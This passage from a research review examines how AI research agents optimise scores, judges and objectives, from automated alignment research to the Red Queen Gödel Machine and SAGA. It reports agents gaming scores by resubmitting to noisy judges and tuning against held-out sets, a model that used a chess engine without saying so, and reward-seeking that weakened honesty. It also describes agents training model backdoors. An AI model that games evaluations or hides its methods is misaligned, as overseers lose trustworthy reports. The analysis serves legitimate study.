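The first task was to teach a model groups of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the rest of a group when given part of it. The score rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well, but the interviews uncovered problems. One agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had given up on the public evaluation and was tuning its work against the held-out score. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in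 a row, hoping for a lucky result.

Copying a competitor is not necessarily gaming, since search systems like AlphaEvolve also build on the best earlier candidates. The other two cases are clearer examples of gaming. Neither spoiled the run as a whole, but they could not be detected from the rising score.

In the second run, the agents had to train a model to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The backdoor had to survive further training without making the model less capable. The score reached its maximum almost immediately. The agents then devised stronger attacks on the backdoor, used these as harder tests, and eventually found a method that withstood random further training. The team considers this by far the most successful of the three runs. When the team repeated the run with one agent fewer, the agents again built harder tests, but their descriptions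 of their work became so hard to understand that the work was difficult to check.

The third task was to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community. Language-model judges scored the post. After about 150 submissions, little had changed except its wording and sentence order. The agents had worked out that the judges gave different scores to the same text, and kept resubmitting it to get a higher score.

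Resubmitting the same text to a noisy judge can raise its best score considerably. If the judge's scores for the text follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 10 submissions will on average score about $1.5\sigma$ above the text's true mean, and the best of 100 about $2.5\sigma$. A real improvement worth $\sigma$, scored once, would on average score lower than either. Scoring the top submission again and using only the new scores would remove this advantage.

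The team told the agents to concentrate on good research, but the agents kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. A later run used a different Claude model, lasted longer and had no such interventions, but the agents behaved in much the same way. There were exceptions. After a restart cleared its context, one agent began collecting data from a research forum. An agent, possibly the same one, returned to real research for a while but resumed chasing the score when it lost first place.

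According to the team, agents pursue the score while they can still raise it and turn to the intended goal when they cannot. This fits all three runs and would also explain why the agents in the second run made their own tests harder. Those tests earned no leaderboard points, so the agents had nothing to gain by making them easy.

But three tasks are too few to establish this, especially as the team chose them as illustrations. The tasks also differed in ways other than whether the score could rise. A stronger attack is an obvious next test for a backdoor, but an argument in a blog post has no obvious next test. The third task fixed the conclusion in advance, which the team suspects made gaming more likely. Repeating a task can show that the behaviour is consistent, but not what causes it. A more informative experiment would rerun the backdoor task with a score that starts low and can keep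 rising.

### Gaming or misunderstanding

Calling a behaviour gaming assumes that the agent could have known what was wanted. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, questioned this assumption using a chess task for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The prompt said that the task would measure "your ability" to play chess, and that only a win would score. Stockfish, a strong chess program, was available on the same computer, and the prompt did not forbid using it. Astra used Stockfish in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final answers.

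Hoang then changed the wording without mentioning the chess program:

| What the task measures, according to the prompt | Games in which Astra used the chess program |
|---|---|
| "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "your own ability", defined at length as relying on one's own thinking | 0 of 5 |
| "your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| "your own ability", defined only as "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

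Five games is a small sample, since a model that used the chess program in 40% of games would still avoid it in all five about 8% of the time. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance, and several other wordings had a similar effect.

Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence of deliberate cheating than it seemed, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. The prompt's author did not want outside help but had not said so. However, Astra may have understood from the start that outside help was unwanted, and used the chess program because nothing clearly ruled it out. A stricter definition would also stop a model that reasoned this way.

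Hoang tested 41 versions of the prompt to find the shortest ones that worked. Brendan Long replied that finding a wording that works after trying many is of limited use, because people need to know what a model will do before they give it the task.

Better wording also leaves the evaluator unchanged. With the wording "your own reasoning", Astra won one game and lost nine, and the win presumably came in the one game where it used the chess program. A search that kept the highest-scoring attempt would have kept that win.

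### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Instructions also have less effect if a model acts on what it thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A model still in training reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

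The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, wanted to measure this tendency systematically. Simply telling a model about its grader is unreliable, because it may not believe the prompt. They therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. For one copy, these documents said that graders reward a certain style of code, while another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the documents reversed the two preferences. The "grader gap" is

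$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the other party's. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the other party has a negative gap.

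Højmark and colleagues applied this to several training stages of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents instead set two other parties against each other, the gap stayed small. To check the method, they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its scores. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

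The effect extended to honesty in a test where a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, and then found it could not finish its task without the tool. In the late version of o3, honest behaviour depended much more on what the model believed graders rewarded than it did in the early version.

This matters for revising an evaluator because a model may learn about a new check and satisfy it without otherwise improving. That is harder when the model has no information about the check. However, the results come from unreleased versions of one model, and the invented documents described the grader's preferences explicitly, while a model would usually have to infer them. Models can also exploit a score without reasoning about the grader, as in Højmark and colleagues' example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests out of habit.

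### Gains that carried over to held-out tests

Optimising a fixed score does not always end badly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe a 2026 project at Anthropic in which teams of five Claude agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of smaller models. Each team worked on one fault, and its score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator computed the share of the possible improvement that a method had achieved:

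$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares and was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. A monitor read the code before each experiment, and the agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a separate benchmark hidden from the agents. A method chosen from the top of each leaderboard reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations tested, and its gains carried over to larger models.

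Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard. There may have been more cases, since one could be confirmed only if a monitor had flagged it.

The choice of evaluator probably explains much of the difference from the less successful cases. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text take control of a model. The winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. The ordinary average of the three figures is about 20%, but the combined score would be zero.

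A repeat of the experiment used jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model comply with harmful requests. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark and raised their scores on it, but their scores on the other benchmarks changed by close to zero on average. On two of the benchmarks, the methods with the largest gains made the model refuse too many harmless requests, and only a separate check excluded those methods.

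An earlier Anthropic project is consistent with this explanation. In it, Claude agents optimised a single score, which measured how closely a model came to one trained on correct labels, with 1 meaning a full match. The Decoder reports that the best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on code, that the improvement disappeared in production, and that the agents repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

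The choice of model does not seem to explain the difference, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in Chen and colleagues' project and also kept resubmitting the blog post when Arcadia Impact repeated its third run. Chen and colleagues' agents started each attempt in a fresh session, which may have helped, as the restart did for one of Arcadia's agents. The faults in Chen and colleagues' project were also easier to measure than the quality of an argument, and the researchers warn that their results may not apply to more open-ended research.

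Even this evaluator had a gap. Its check on general abilities included a test of how well a model follows instructions, but the check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to pass the check, but all ten scores would rarely fall by chance alone.

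## Experiments in which learned judges are replaced during the search

Chen and colleagues could score their agents' methods with benchmarks. Research papers and mathematical proofs rarely have such a measure, so the evaluator is often a judge, and several systems from 2026 revise the judge during the search. The judge and the solver (the agent whose work it scores) may then change together in ways that keep scores high without improving the work, as with Cartlidge's chess players who lose on purpose when playing black. Preventing this requires something outside the pair to constrain the judge.

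### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces a judge

Iacob and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine to improve solvers and judges together. Its candidates are workspaces, each a bundle of code and prompts containing a solver, a judge and a "meta-agent" that can edit all of them, itself included. In one domain the solver writes research papers and the judge reviews them. In another the solver writes proofs for Olympiad problems and the judge grades them. The search works as follows:

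1. The system freezes one judge for a stretch of the search called an epoch.
2. During the epoch, it either has a meta-agent edit a workspace, which adds a new workspace to the archive, or tests an existing workspace on one task. The frozen judge marks the solver's work as a success or a failure.
3. Meanwhile, the system tests the judges in the other workspaces on an anchor of examples with known verdicts.
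4. At the next checkpoint, it compares the frozen judge with these challengers, using a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy on the anchor. A challenger takes over only if its estimate is strictly higher.
5. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge and begins a new epoch.

The anchor for papers is a set of real accept or reject decisions, and the anchor for proofs is a set of human grades. Step 4 normally uses only these anchors, so a judge cannot be promoted for giving the solver high marks.

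### The cautious estimate

Suppose a judge has given $S$ correct verdicts and $F$ wrong ones on the anchor. The system ranks it by

$$\text{Quantile}_{0.05}\big[\text{Beta}(1 + S,\ 1 + F)\big].$$

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible accuracy is, given these results and no earlier opinion about the judge. The formula takes the 5th percentile, so there is a 95% probability that the judge's true accuracy is higher than this number.

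| Correct verdicts | Raw accuracy | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

A judge with 70 correct verdicts out of 100 therefore beats one with 8 out of 10, because luck can affect ten results much more. But a challenger can still win by luck. One with 9 correct out of 10 would replace the judge with 70 out of 100, even though a challenger whose true accuracy was also 70% would do at least that well about 15% of the time. The search may also compare many challengers at one checkpoint, which makes a lucky win more likely. The system considers any challenger with at least five results.

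### Deleting the old judge's scores

Suppose a lenient judge accepted 40 of 50 papers from one workspace, and its stricter replacement accepts 5 of the next 20. The workspace's combined acceptance rate is 45 out of 70, or 64%. A newer workspace, scored only by the strict judge, has 8 acceptances out of 20, or 40%. The first workspace has the higher overall rate, although the strict judge accepted only 25% of the papers it scored from there. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) makes the general point that scores can change because the judge has changed, even when the answers stay the same.

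The system deletes only the scores that depended on the old judge. It keeps the results of executable tests, the anchor results and the papers or proofs themselves, which the new judge can score when the search returns to them.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* reports a control run that kept the old scores. In that run, after a judge was replaced, the ranking of workspaces had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the previous ranking, where 1 means the same order. When the old scores were deleted, the correlation settled well below 1. Deletion evidently lets a new judge redirect the search, but this does not show that the new direction is better. In the paper domain, the judges reached 95.0% accuracy on the anchor with deletion and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of error of more than 10 points.

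Deletion also costs money, because the new judge has to score old work again. The system limits this by doubling the interval between checkpoints. If it makes $B$ evaluations in total and each checkpoint comes $\rho$ times as late as the one before, the number of old scores it has to replace is at most

$$B + \frac{B}{\rho} + \frac{B}{\rho^2} + \dots = \frac{\rho B}{\rho - 1}.$$

With $\rho = 2$ the bound is $2B$, which is 24,576 for the main runs' budget of 12,288 evaluations. Replacing the judge after every evaluation could require about 75 million.

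The theoretical guarantee applies within an epoch, where each workspace has a fixed probability of success on each task, provided the company supplying the language model doesn't change it partway through. Existing results for searches with a fixed evaluator then apply. The guarantee does not cover the solver's progress from one epoch to the next, because the evaluator changes.

The guarantee for judges extends across epochs, at least when the anchor stays the same. If the system measures every judge on the whole anchor, each replacement raises accuracy on the anchor. If the accuracy estimates can be off by up to $\eta$, a new judge can be up to $2\eta$ less accurate than the old one. For example, with errors of up to 5 percentage points, a replacement could lower accuracy by up to 10 points.

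### Results on coding tasks

Programs have executable tests, so a judge is optional here. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of difficult software tasks, the system scored each coder using both the tests and a code reviewer that it kept replacing. The best coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks. The best coder from HGM-H, which uses the same kind of tree search with a fixed evaluator, passed 75.0%. GPT-6 Astra, the model inside both coders, passed 68.8% in a simple standard setup at the same level of reasoning effort.

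The system's lead over HGM-H comes from one search of each kind and only 28 held-out tasks, of which the system solved 23 and HGM-H solved 21. When both coders used high reasoning effort, the lead shrank to 24 against 23. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the system scored 71.7% and HGM-H scored 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, though the system used fewer tokens.

It is also doubtful that the reviewer's verdicts produced the gain on DeepSWE. The system replaced the reviewer 11 times, and the best coder had already appeared after the third replacement. Every reviewer before the last replacement accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* concedes that such reviewers give the search almost no signal.

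The last reviewer was better at telling passing patches from failing ones. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for its predecessors. But it also accepted only 47% of the passing ones, down from 89%. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 64%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A judge could also help because the coder and the reviewer share much of their code. Of the accepted patches that changed code, 83% altered shared parts or both roles, so an edit that improves how the reviewer reads a repository may also help the coder. If this is the explanation, the benefit comes from giving the meta-agent a second task. An experiment could test this by keeping the evolving reviewer but withholding its verdicts from the search.

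In another experiment, the same system used no learned judge and made the tasks harder at each checkpoint. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the later tasks put obstacles in its path. The held-out task was jumping. All five searches with the changing tasks produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five searches with a fixed task. The main comparison repeats each search only in this domain.

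### Papers scored by other judges

In the research-paper task, each solver wrote 100 papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Four reviewers, all language models following different instructions, decided which to accept. The table also shows how often each reviewer accepted papers by humans, half of which had been accepted in reality.

| Reviewer | Human papers accepted | HGM-H writer's papers accepted | Best Red Queen writer's papers accepted |
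|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana prompt | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| DGM-H | 25% | 12% | 40% |
| HGM-H | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen, final reviewer | 32% | 10% | 31% |
| Average of the four | 29% | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The gain from 21.8% to 40.5% remains when the system's own reviewer is excluded, with averages of about 26% and 44%. The longer search that produced the best writer accounts for little of the gain, since a writer found after about as much search as HGM-H's reached 38.8%.

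It is less clear what the gain means. The reviewers disagree widely, accepting between 5% and 86% of the same papers. They also share a weakness, because they all ran on GPT-5.5, the model that wrote the papers. No human expert read any of the papers. Luo and colleagues' experiment with AI scientist systems gives another reason for caution, because a model that saw only the finished paper could barely detect serious faults in the research.

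The baseline may also be too easy to beat. HGM-H's frozen judge for paper writing seems to have been the Sakana prompt. If so, it rejected 99% of the papers from even the best writer that HGM-H found, which left the search with very little signal for comparing writers. A more lenient judge might have produced much of the gain without being replaced.

A smaller experiment with a different model tested replacement more directly. A fixed reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish better writing from worse. With replacement, the writer's acceptance rate stayed around 90%. But each run used its own reviewer, so these rates don't show which writer was better.

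### Proofs and the system's own grader

The results for proofs depend on which graders are on the panel. Three graders scored proofs of 20 Olympiad problems on a scale from 0 to 7. The static prover is a hand-designed pipeline for such problems.

| Prover | Average from three graders | Average without the Red Queen grader | Proofs with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static prover | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
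| HGM-H | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Best Red Queen prover | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The system's prover leads only when the panel includes the grader that evolved with it. These averages imply that this grader gave the prover about 4.9, while the other two gave it 4.03. All three graders gave the static prover nearly the same mark.

One explanation is that the prover learned to satisfy its own grader. Another is that this grader is right and the others are too strict, since on a separate set of proofs it agreed with human grades more closely than they did. Human marks for these 20 sets of proofs would show which explanation is right. The system's prover still leads HGM-H when the system's grader is excluded, but the standard error of each three-grader average is about 0.4 points. At a more similar search cost, the system's prover and HGM-H's both averaged 3.73.

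An ablation with a cheaper model compared graders on 548 proofs with human marks. The full system's grader matched the human mark exactly on 67.3% of them. In a control where the grader's code could still evolve but the judge guiding the search stayed fixed, agreement was 65.7%. This suggests that testing graders against human marks accounts for most of their improvement, and that using the improved grader to guide the search does little to improve the grader itself. The full system's prover scored 3.60 and the control's scored 3.05, a larger difference, but the margins of error overlap heavily.

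### Judges that favour AI-written papers

The HGM-H reviewer accepted 45% of the human papers but between 64% and 86% of the papers from the AI writers, a rate 1.42 to 1.91 times as high. The anchor could not reveal this bias because it contains only human papers.

The system's remedy is an adversarial pool. When a new reviewer takes over, the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted go into the pool, and later challengers earn credit for rejecting them. Their score becomes

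$$\frac{p_+}{2} + \frac{p_-}{4} + \frac{r}{4},$$

where $p_+$ is accuracy on human papers that deserve acceptance, $p_-$ is accuracy on human papers that deserve rejection, and $r$ is the share of the pool that the reviewer rejects. Rejecting everything earns only 0.5, the same as accepting everything, so a reviewer has to discriminate to do better.

The search had already produced reviewers with different instructions. One was instructed to accept a paper with a coherent contribution despite flaws in presentation. Another was instructed to require all of novelty, sound methods and supporting evidence, and not to be swayed by fluent writing. The pool shifted the selection to the stricter reviewer, which accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of those by the system's own writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for HGM-H's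 reviewer.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* describes this reviewer as equally stringent on human and AI work, but this holds for only some writers. The same reviewer accepted 10% of the papers by HGM-H's writer. Equal acceptance rates would also be fair only if the two groups of papers were equally good, which nobody measured. If the AI-written papers were worse, accepting both groups at the same rate would be too lenient towards the AI-written ones.

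The pool has a similar problem, because it counts every acceptance of an AI-written paper by the old reviewer as a mistake, though some of the papers may have deserved acceptance. The requirement for how a reviewer should treat a well-written paper from an AI system is partly undecided, and using the pool settles it without anyone having examined the papers.

### What an anchor cannot credit

An anchor rewards a judge for agreeing with existing verdicts, including mistaken ones. Suppose 10 out of 100 verdicts in the anchor are wrong because the human reviewers missed a flaw. A judge that finds every flaw scores 90%, while one that repeats the reviewers' mistakes scores 100% and wins the comparison. The anchor can expose a judge's omissions and implementation errors only where the human verdicts are right. Where reviewers disagree about what makes a paper good, scoring against the anchor counts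 whatever decisions they happened to make as correct.

To get past this limit, Iacob and colleagues propose adding other objectives, with the anchor "demoted from target to guardrail". They present the adversarial pool as a first small example. The pool revealed a difference between human-written and AI-written papers that the anchor did not contain.

But the formula for the pool isn't a guardrail, because it sets no minimum accuracy and lets judges trade one kind of accuracy for another. A reviewer that rejects 20 percentage points more of the pool can lose almost 10 points of accuracy on the human papers that deserve acceptance and still score higher overall. An ordinary guardrail would disqualify any judge below a fixed level on the anchor, and the new objective would then rank the rest. Even then, showing that the new objective is a good one would take separate evidence.

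### Smaller anchors and judges without labels

Large sets of human verdicts are expensive. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to manage with ten reference items. Their evaluator combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault. One search adds, changes and removes detectors to make the combination agree with the reference items, and a second search uses the evaluator to improve an agent's skills. Because the detectors are separate, a person can inspect what makes up the score.

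Ten items are so few that a detector could match them all by chance. If each had a pass or fail label, a detector that guessed at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, and a search through 1,000 such detectors would have a 62% chance of finding one that did. As safeguards, Zhang and colleagues favour detectors that fit a consensus about unlabelled outputs, and they audit the result on a second anchor that the search never reads.

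In programming, database queries and report writing, skill search with the evolved evaluator achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same search achieved with correct answers or the best available rubric. When Zhang and colleagues removed the anchor checks, the evaluator became a vacuous detector, which is direct evidence that the checks had kept it meaningful.

It did not prevent all gaming. In report writing, the agent's skills evolved to exploit the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. A judge that knew the task then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs for which it named a winner. The fix therefore relied on an evaluator outside both searches, and the evidence that it worked is again a judge's preference.

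*DUET* revises its judge without labels. The judge's prompt changes in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered rounds, which makes later changes in performance easier to trace to one of them. An update agent reads the judge's reports, checks them against the files the solver produced, and proposes a small edit. The number of edits it may make falls as the process continues. *DUET* uses a labelled validation set only to choose when to stop and which saved version to return.

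That choice can discard a pair that has drifted but cannot correct it. *DUET* also reports similar performance from a version that skips validation and runs for a fixed number of rounds. In that version, the only restraints on drift are the checks against real files, the limits on editing and the unchanged language model. They may be enough for short runs. But when the system took tasks in a fixed order instead of concentrating on those with changing scores, the judge's agreement with the reference on a finance benchmark fell from 67.9% to 62.7%.

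Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, make even this final choice without labels. Their system works on one task at a time, and its judge uses tools to inspect what the solver did. In one example, the solver had to prepare a budget workbook. The first judge looked only for the right labels and headers in the workbook. The revised judge read the cells, so it could check whether the expenses added up.

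A fixed reviewer decides whether a revised judge is better by comparing how well the evidence supports the old and new judges' reports on the same work. It then repeats the comparison with the order of the reports reversed, and the system adopts the new judge only if it wins both times. A change to the solver must separately pass a test on a fresh attempt, so it gets no credit for choosing an old output again. The system resets everything after the task, which leaves little time for drift.

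### Whether a better judge improves the solver

The results in *DUET* do not show the judge and the solver improving together, which they should do if revising the judge is what helps the solver. The last column gives the judge's agreement with each benchmark's own evaluator about which of two outputs is better.

| Benchmark | Solver at the start | Best method with a fixed judge | Solver with DUET | Judge's agreement, before and after |
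|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 67.9 → 75.0 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 80.3 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 88.7 → 89.3 |
| GDPval (professional documents) | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 68.4 → 78.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 71.9 → 72.8 |

The solver gained most on the two benchmarks where the judge hardly changed. *DUET* suggests that the test pairs for those benchmarks were too coarse to reveal a better judge, because one output in each pair passed and the other failed. That is plausible for τ²-Bench, where the first judge already agreed with the reference 89% of the time. It is less plausible for SpreadsheetBench, where a judge with 72% agreement could still improve considerably on such coarse pairs.

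When the researchers started both agents with deliberately harmful prompts on the finance benchmark, the solver improved from 91.1 to 95.8 while the judge's agreement rose only from 68.0% to 68.8%. Parts of the method other than the judge's improvement therefore probably account for much of the solver's progress. DUET still beat the two comparison methods on all four benchmarks when it used each benchmark's own evaluator as a fixed judge, with no co-evolution.

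The finance judge improved more when the solver changed too. Its agreement with the reference rose to 75.0%, compared with 68.8% when the solver was fixed. However, the reference on that benchmark is a language model, so higher agreement may partly mean that the judge has learned that model's preferences. *DUET* acknowledges that its evaluation used no human judgments.

Lin and colleagues tested this more cleanly by having different judges choose the best of the same six finished outputs for each task in AutomationBench, a set of 600 office workflows. The final judges' choices passed 4.6 percentage points more often than the initial judge's. Since the judges all chose from the same outputs, better judging must explain the difference.

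In the full system, the contribution of revising the judge is smaller:

| Version of the system | AutomationBench | Banking tasks | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Judge inspects but never changes | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Judge changes but cannot inspect | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Search guided by benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

Revising the judge adds between 1.3 and 2.4 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Letting the judge inspect the results adds slightly more on each benchmark. The gains appear on all three benchmarks, which makes a real effect more likely, but on two of them the gap to the search that used benchmark scores remains large.

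Lin and colleagues also report beating their adaptation of the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which scored 33.7% on AutomationBench, 41.2% on the banking tasks and 80.1% on GDPval. Like the other methods in the comparison, the adaptation had to work without an anchor, which is the original system's main safeguard. The result therefore shows that replacing judges on the basis of their own observations works less well than inspecting the work and comparing reports, but it provides little evidence about the original system.

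Inspection can keep the judge and solver from agreeing that a missing file exists, but both can still misread the same evidence, especially since one language model played the solver, the judge and the reviewer. In one finance task, the judge mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose an output that failed. The system also keeps the user's request fixed, so if the request leaves a requirement undecided, even inspecting every cell of a workbook may not show the judge which answer the user would want.

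## Experiments in which agents write new objectives

Revising a judge changes how it checks the work, but not the request it applies. Some systems let agents change what the score measures. The agents examine the candidates from one search, write new objectives and run the next search with them. This automates the kind of revision that Bérczi made by hand.

### A search inside a search

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes such systems as two nested optimisation problems. With the signs changed so that higher is better, the form is

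$$\max_{\lambda} \ \Phi(\lambda, x^*(\lambda)) \quad \text{where} \quad x^*(\lambda) \in \arg\max_{x} \Psi(x, \lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the set of objectives and their weights, and $\Psi(x, \lambda)$ is candidate $x$'s score under them. The inner search finds $x^*(\lambda)$, the best candidate for the current objectives. The outer loop then changes $\lambda$ to improve $\Phi$, a separate evaluation of that candidate by simulation or experiment, or against a broader goal. In the earlier example with $U = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + \sqrt{c}$, an outer loop that could measure $U$ would add $c$ to the score, because the inner search would then end at $U = 6$ instead of $4.90$.

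If a computer could calculate $\Phi$ quickly, the inner search could use it directly. When $\Phi$ requires a laboratory experiment or has no agreed definition, the outer loop has to work without it, usually by having a language model compare the results with a written goal. Dong warns that convergence results cover only the mathematical problem a system actually solves, not open-ended scientific validity.

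### How SAGA revises its objectives

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, present SAGA, a system for designing molecules, materials and chemical processes. A user describes the goal in ordinary language and can add background notes, initial objectives and initial candidates. Four modules then work in turn:

1. The planner reads the goal, the notes and a report on the last search. It proposes objectives, each with a description, a direction (maximise or minimise) and, if needed, a weight.
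2. The implementer looks for an existing scoring function that fits each objective. If there is none, it researches methods on the web, writes the code and tests it. It returns an objective to the planner if it finds no reliable way to compute it.
3. The optimiser runs the inner search. By default, a language model proposes new candidates from the current ones and the best scorers survive.
4. The analyser tracks the scores, writes code to examine individual candidates, and reports problems to the planner. It also decides whether to stop.

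Scientists can take part at three levels. In co-pilot mode, they review both the planner's objectives and the analyser's report. In one run, a chemist thought some of the top ten molecules would be hard to make and asked for a score that measures this. In semi-pilot mode, scientists comment only on the report. One wrote that predicted activity was still low, and the planner worked out which weights to change. In autopilot mode, nobody intervenes.

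No module computes $\Phi$. In autopilot mode, language models decide whether the new objectives serve the goal and whether the result is good enough. Du and colleagues hide a set of evaluation metrics from the agents, but they apply these metrics to the candidates only after the search, so the metrics cannot be used to correct the outer loop while it runs.

### Antibiotics that scored well and looked wrong

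In the antibiotic task, SAGA had to design small molecules that kill bacteria without harming human cells. The five initial objectives were predicted antibacterial activity, difference from known antibiotics, low predicted toxicity, absence of common antibiotic structures, and similarity to compounds that suppliers can make.

Du and colleagues also ran the optimiser alone with these objectives fixed. It over-optimised predicted activity, and its molecules scored much lower on drug-likeness, a standard measure that combines properties such as size and flexibility.

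The same problem appeared in the first round of an autopilot run of the full system. Average predicted activity rose from 0.0008 to 0.1051, while drug-likeness fell by 0.054 to 0.725. The analyser found that the two were negatively correlated, and that 80% of the high-activity molecules contained primary amines and 40% contained morpholine rings, both of which the body tends to break down quickly.

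The planner responded with two new scores. One starts from the standard drug-likeness measure and reduces it for molecules that are too heavy, too flexible or too flat. The other estimates metabolic stability by counting four kinds of vulnerable group:

$$\max(0,\ 1 - 0.15\,n_{\text{amine}} - 0.12\,n_{\text{morpholine}} - 0.18\,n_{\text{phenol}} - 0.10\,n_{\text{carbonyl}}).$$

A molecule with two primary amines and one morpholine ring scores 0.58. With these scores included, the search moved towards molecules with both high predicted activity and high drug-likeness.

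The stability score is a proxy, and a search can satisfy it by using vulnerable groups that are not on the list. The score also seems to contain an implementation error. Its last term should count aldehydes and ketones, but the published search pattern also matches many amides, which are very common in drugs. Paracetamol, which has one phenol and one such amide, would score 0.72 instead of the intended 0.82. Du and colleagues report that experts examined the new functions and confirmed that they were correct, so either the experts missed this error or the code differs from the published pattern.

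The comparison with fixed objectives is also less demanding than it looks. The background notes already included a request for "good drug likeness-related properties", but the initial scores left them out. SAGA usefully corrected this omission by rereading the request, but a person could have avoided it by turning the whole request into scores at the start. Metabolic stability is closer to a new idea. However, Du and colleagues found that objectives added after the first round did not obviously improve the share of molecules passing the hidden metrics. None of those metrics measures metabolic stability, so they could not have shown its benefit directly.

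Du and colleagues also gave the new objectives to REINVENT4, an existing molecule generator, and its results improved, so the gain does not depend on SAGA's own optimiser. The three modes performed about equally well because they arrived at similar objectives. This suggests that a language model can supply requirements that any medicinal chemist would recognise, but it gives little evidence about requirements on which chemists disagree.

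SAGA also has to settle trade-offs. In a task about separating two liquids, a search that rewarded only purity added equipment that did nothing for the separation, because the score didn't penalise extra equipment. SAGA added objectives for process complexity and the intensity of material flows, which led to more practical designs. But whoever will run the plant should decide how much purity to give up for a simpler one, and in autopilot mode the planner decides this by choosing a weight.

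### Laboratory tests and the missing control

Du and colleagues tested 28 compounds on *E. coli*. At 128 micrograms per millilitre, four of them reduced bacterial growth by more than 80% when combined with polymyxin B nonapeptide, a substance that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to penetrate. One of the four worked down to 16 micrograms per millilitre, while the others needed 128. Of the four, only compound 8 showed minimal toxicity in two human cell lines at its effective dose. It is structurally unlike any known antibiotic, but Du and colleagues acknowledge that it needs to be more potent and enter bacteria more easily.

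These laboratory results are much stronger evidence than the computed scores. The same predictor supplied both the activity objective and the activity metric in the final evaluation, so a molecule that exploited its errors would score well on both. Those errors don't affect whether bacteria grow in a dish, and the search did not use the laboratory results. The supplement also describes the task as targeting *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a different bacterium from the one tested in the laboratory, which makes this a harder test of the predictor.

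However, the tests do not show that revising the objectives helped, because Du and colleagues report no control that tested compounds from the fixed-objective search. The 28 compounds tested were close relatives of SAGA's designs, available from two suppliers, and an expert chose them by hand from those that passed the computed thresholds. Compounds for a control would therefore need to be selected in the same way. At least some of the 28 came from co-pilot runs, in which scientists had also shaped the objectives.

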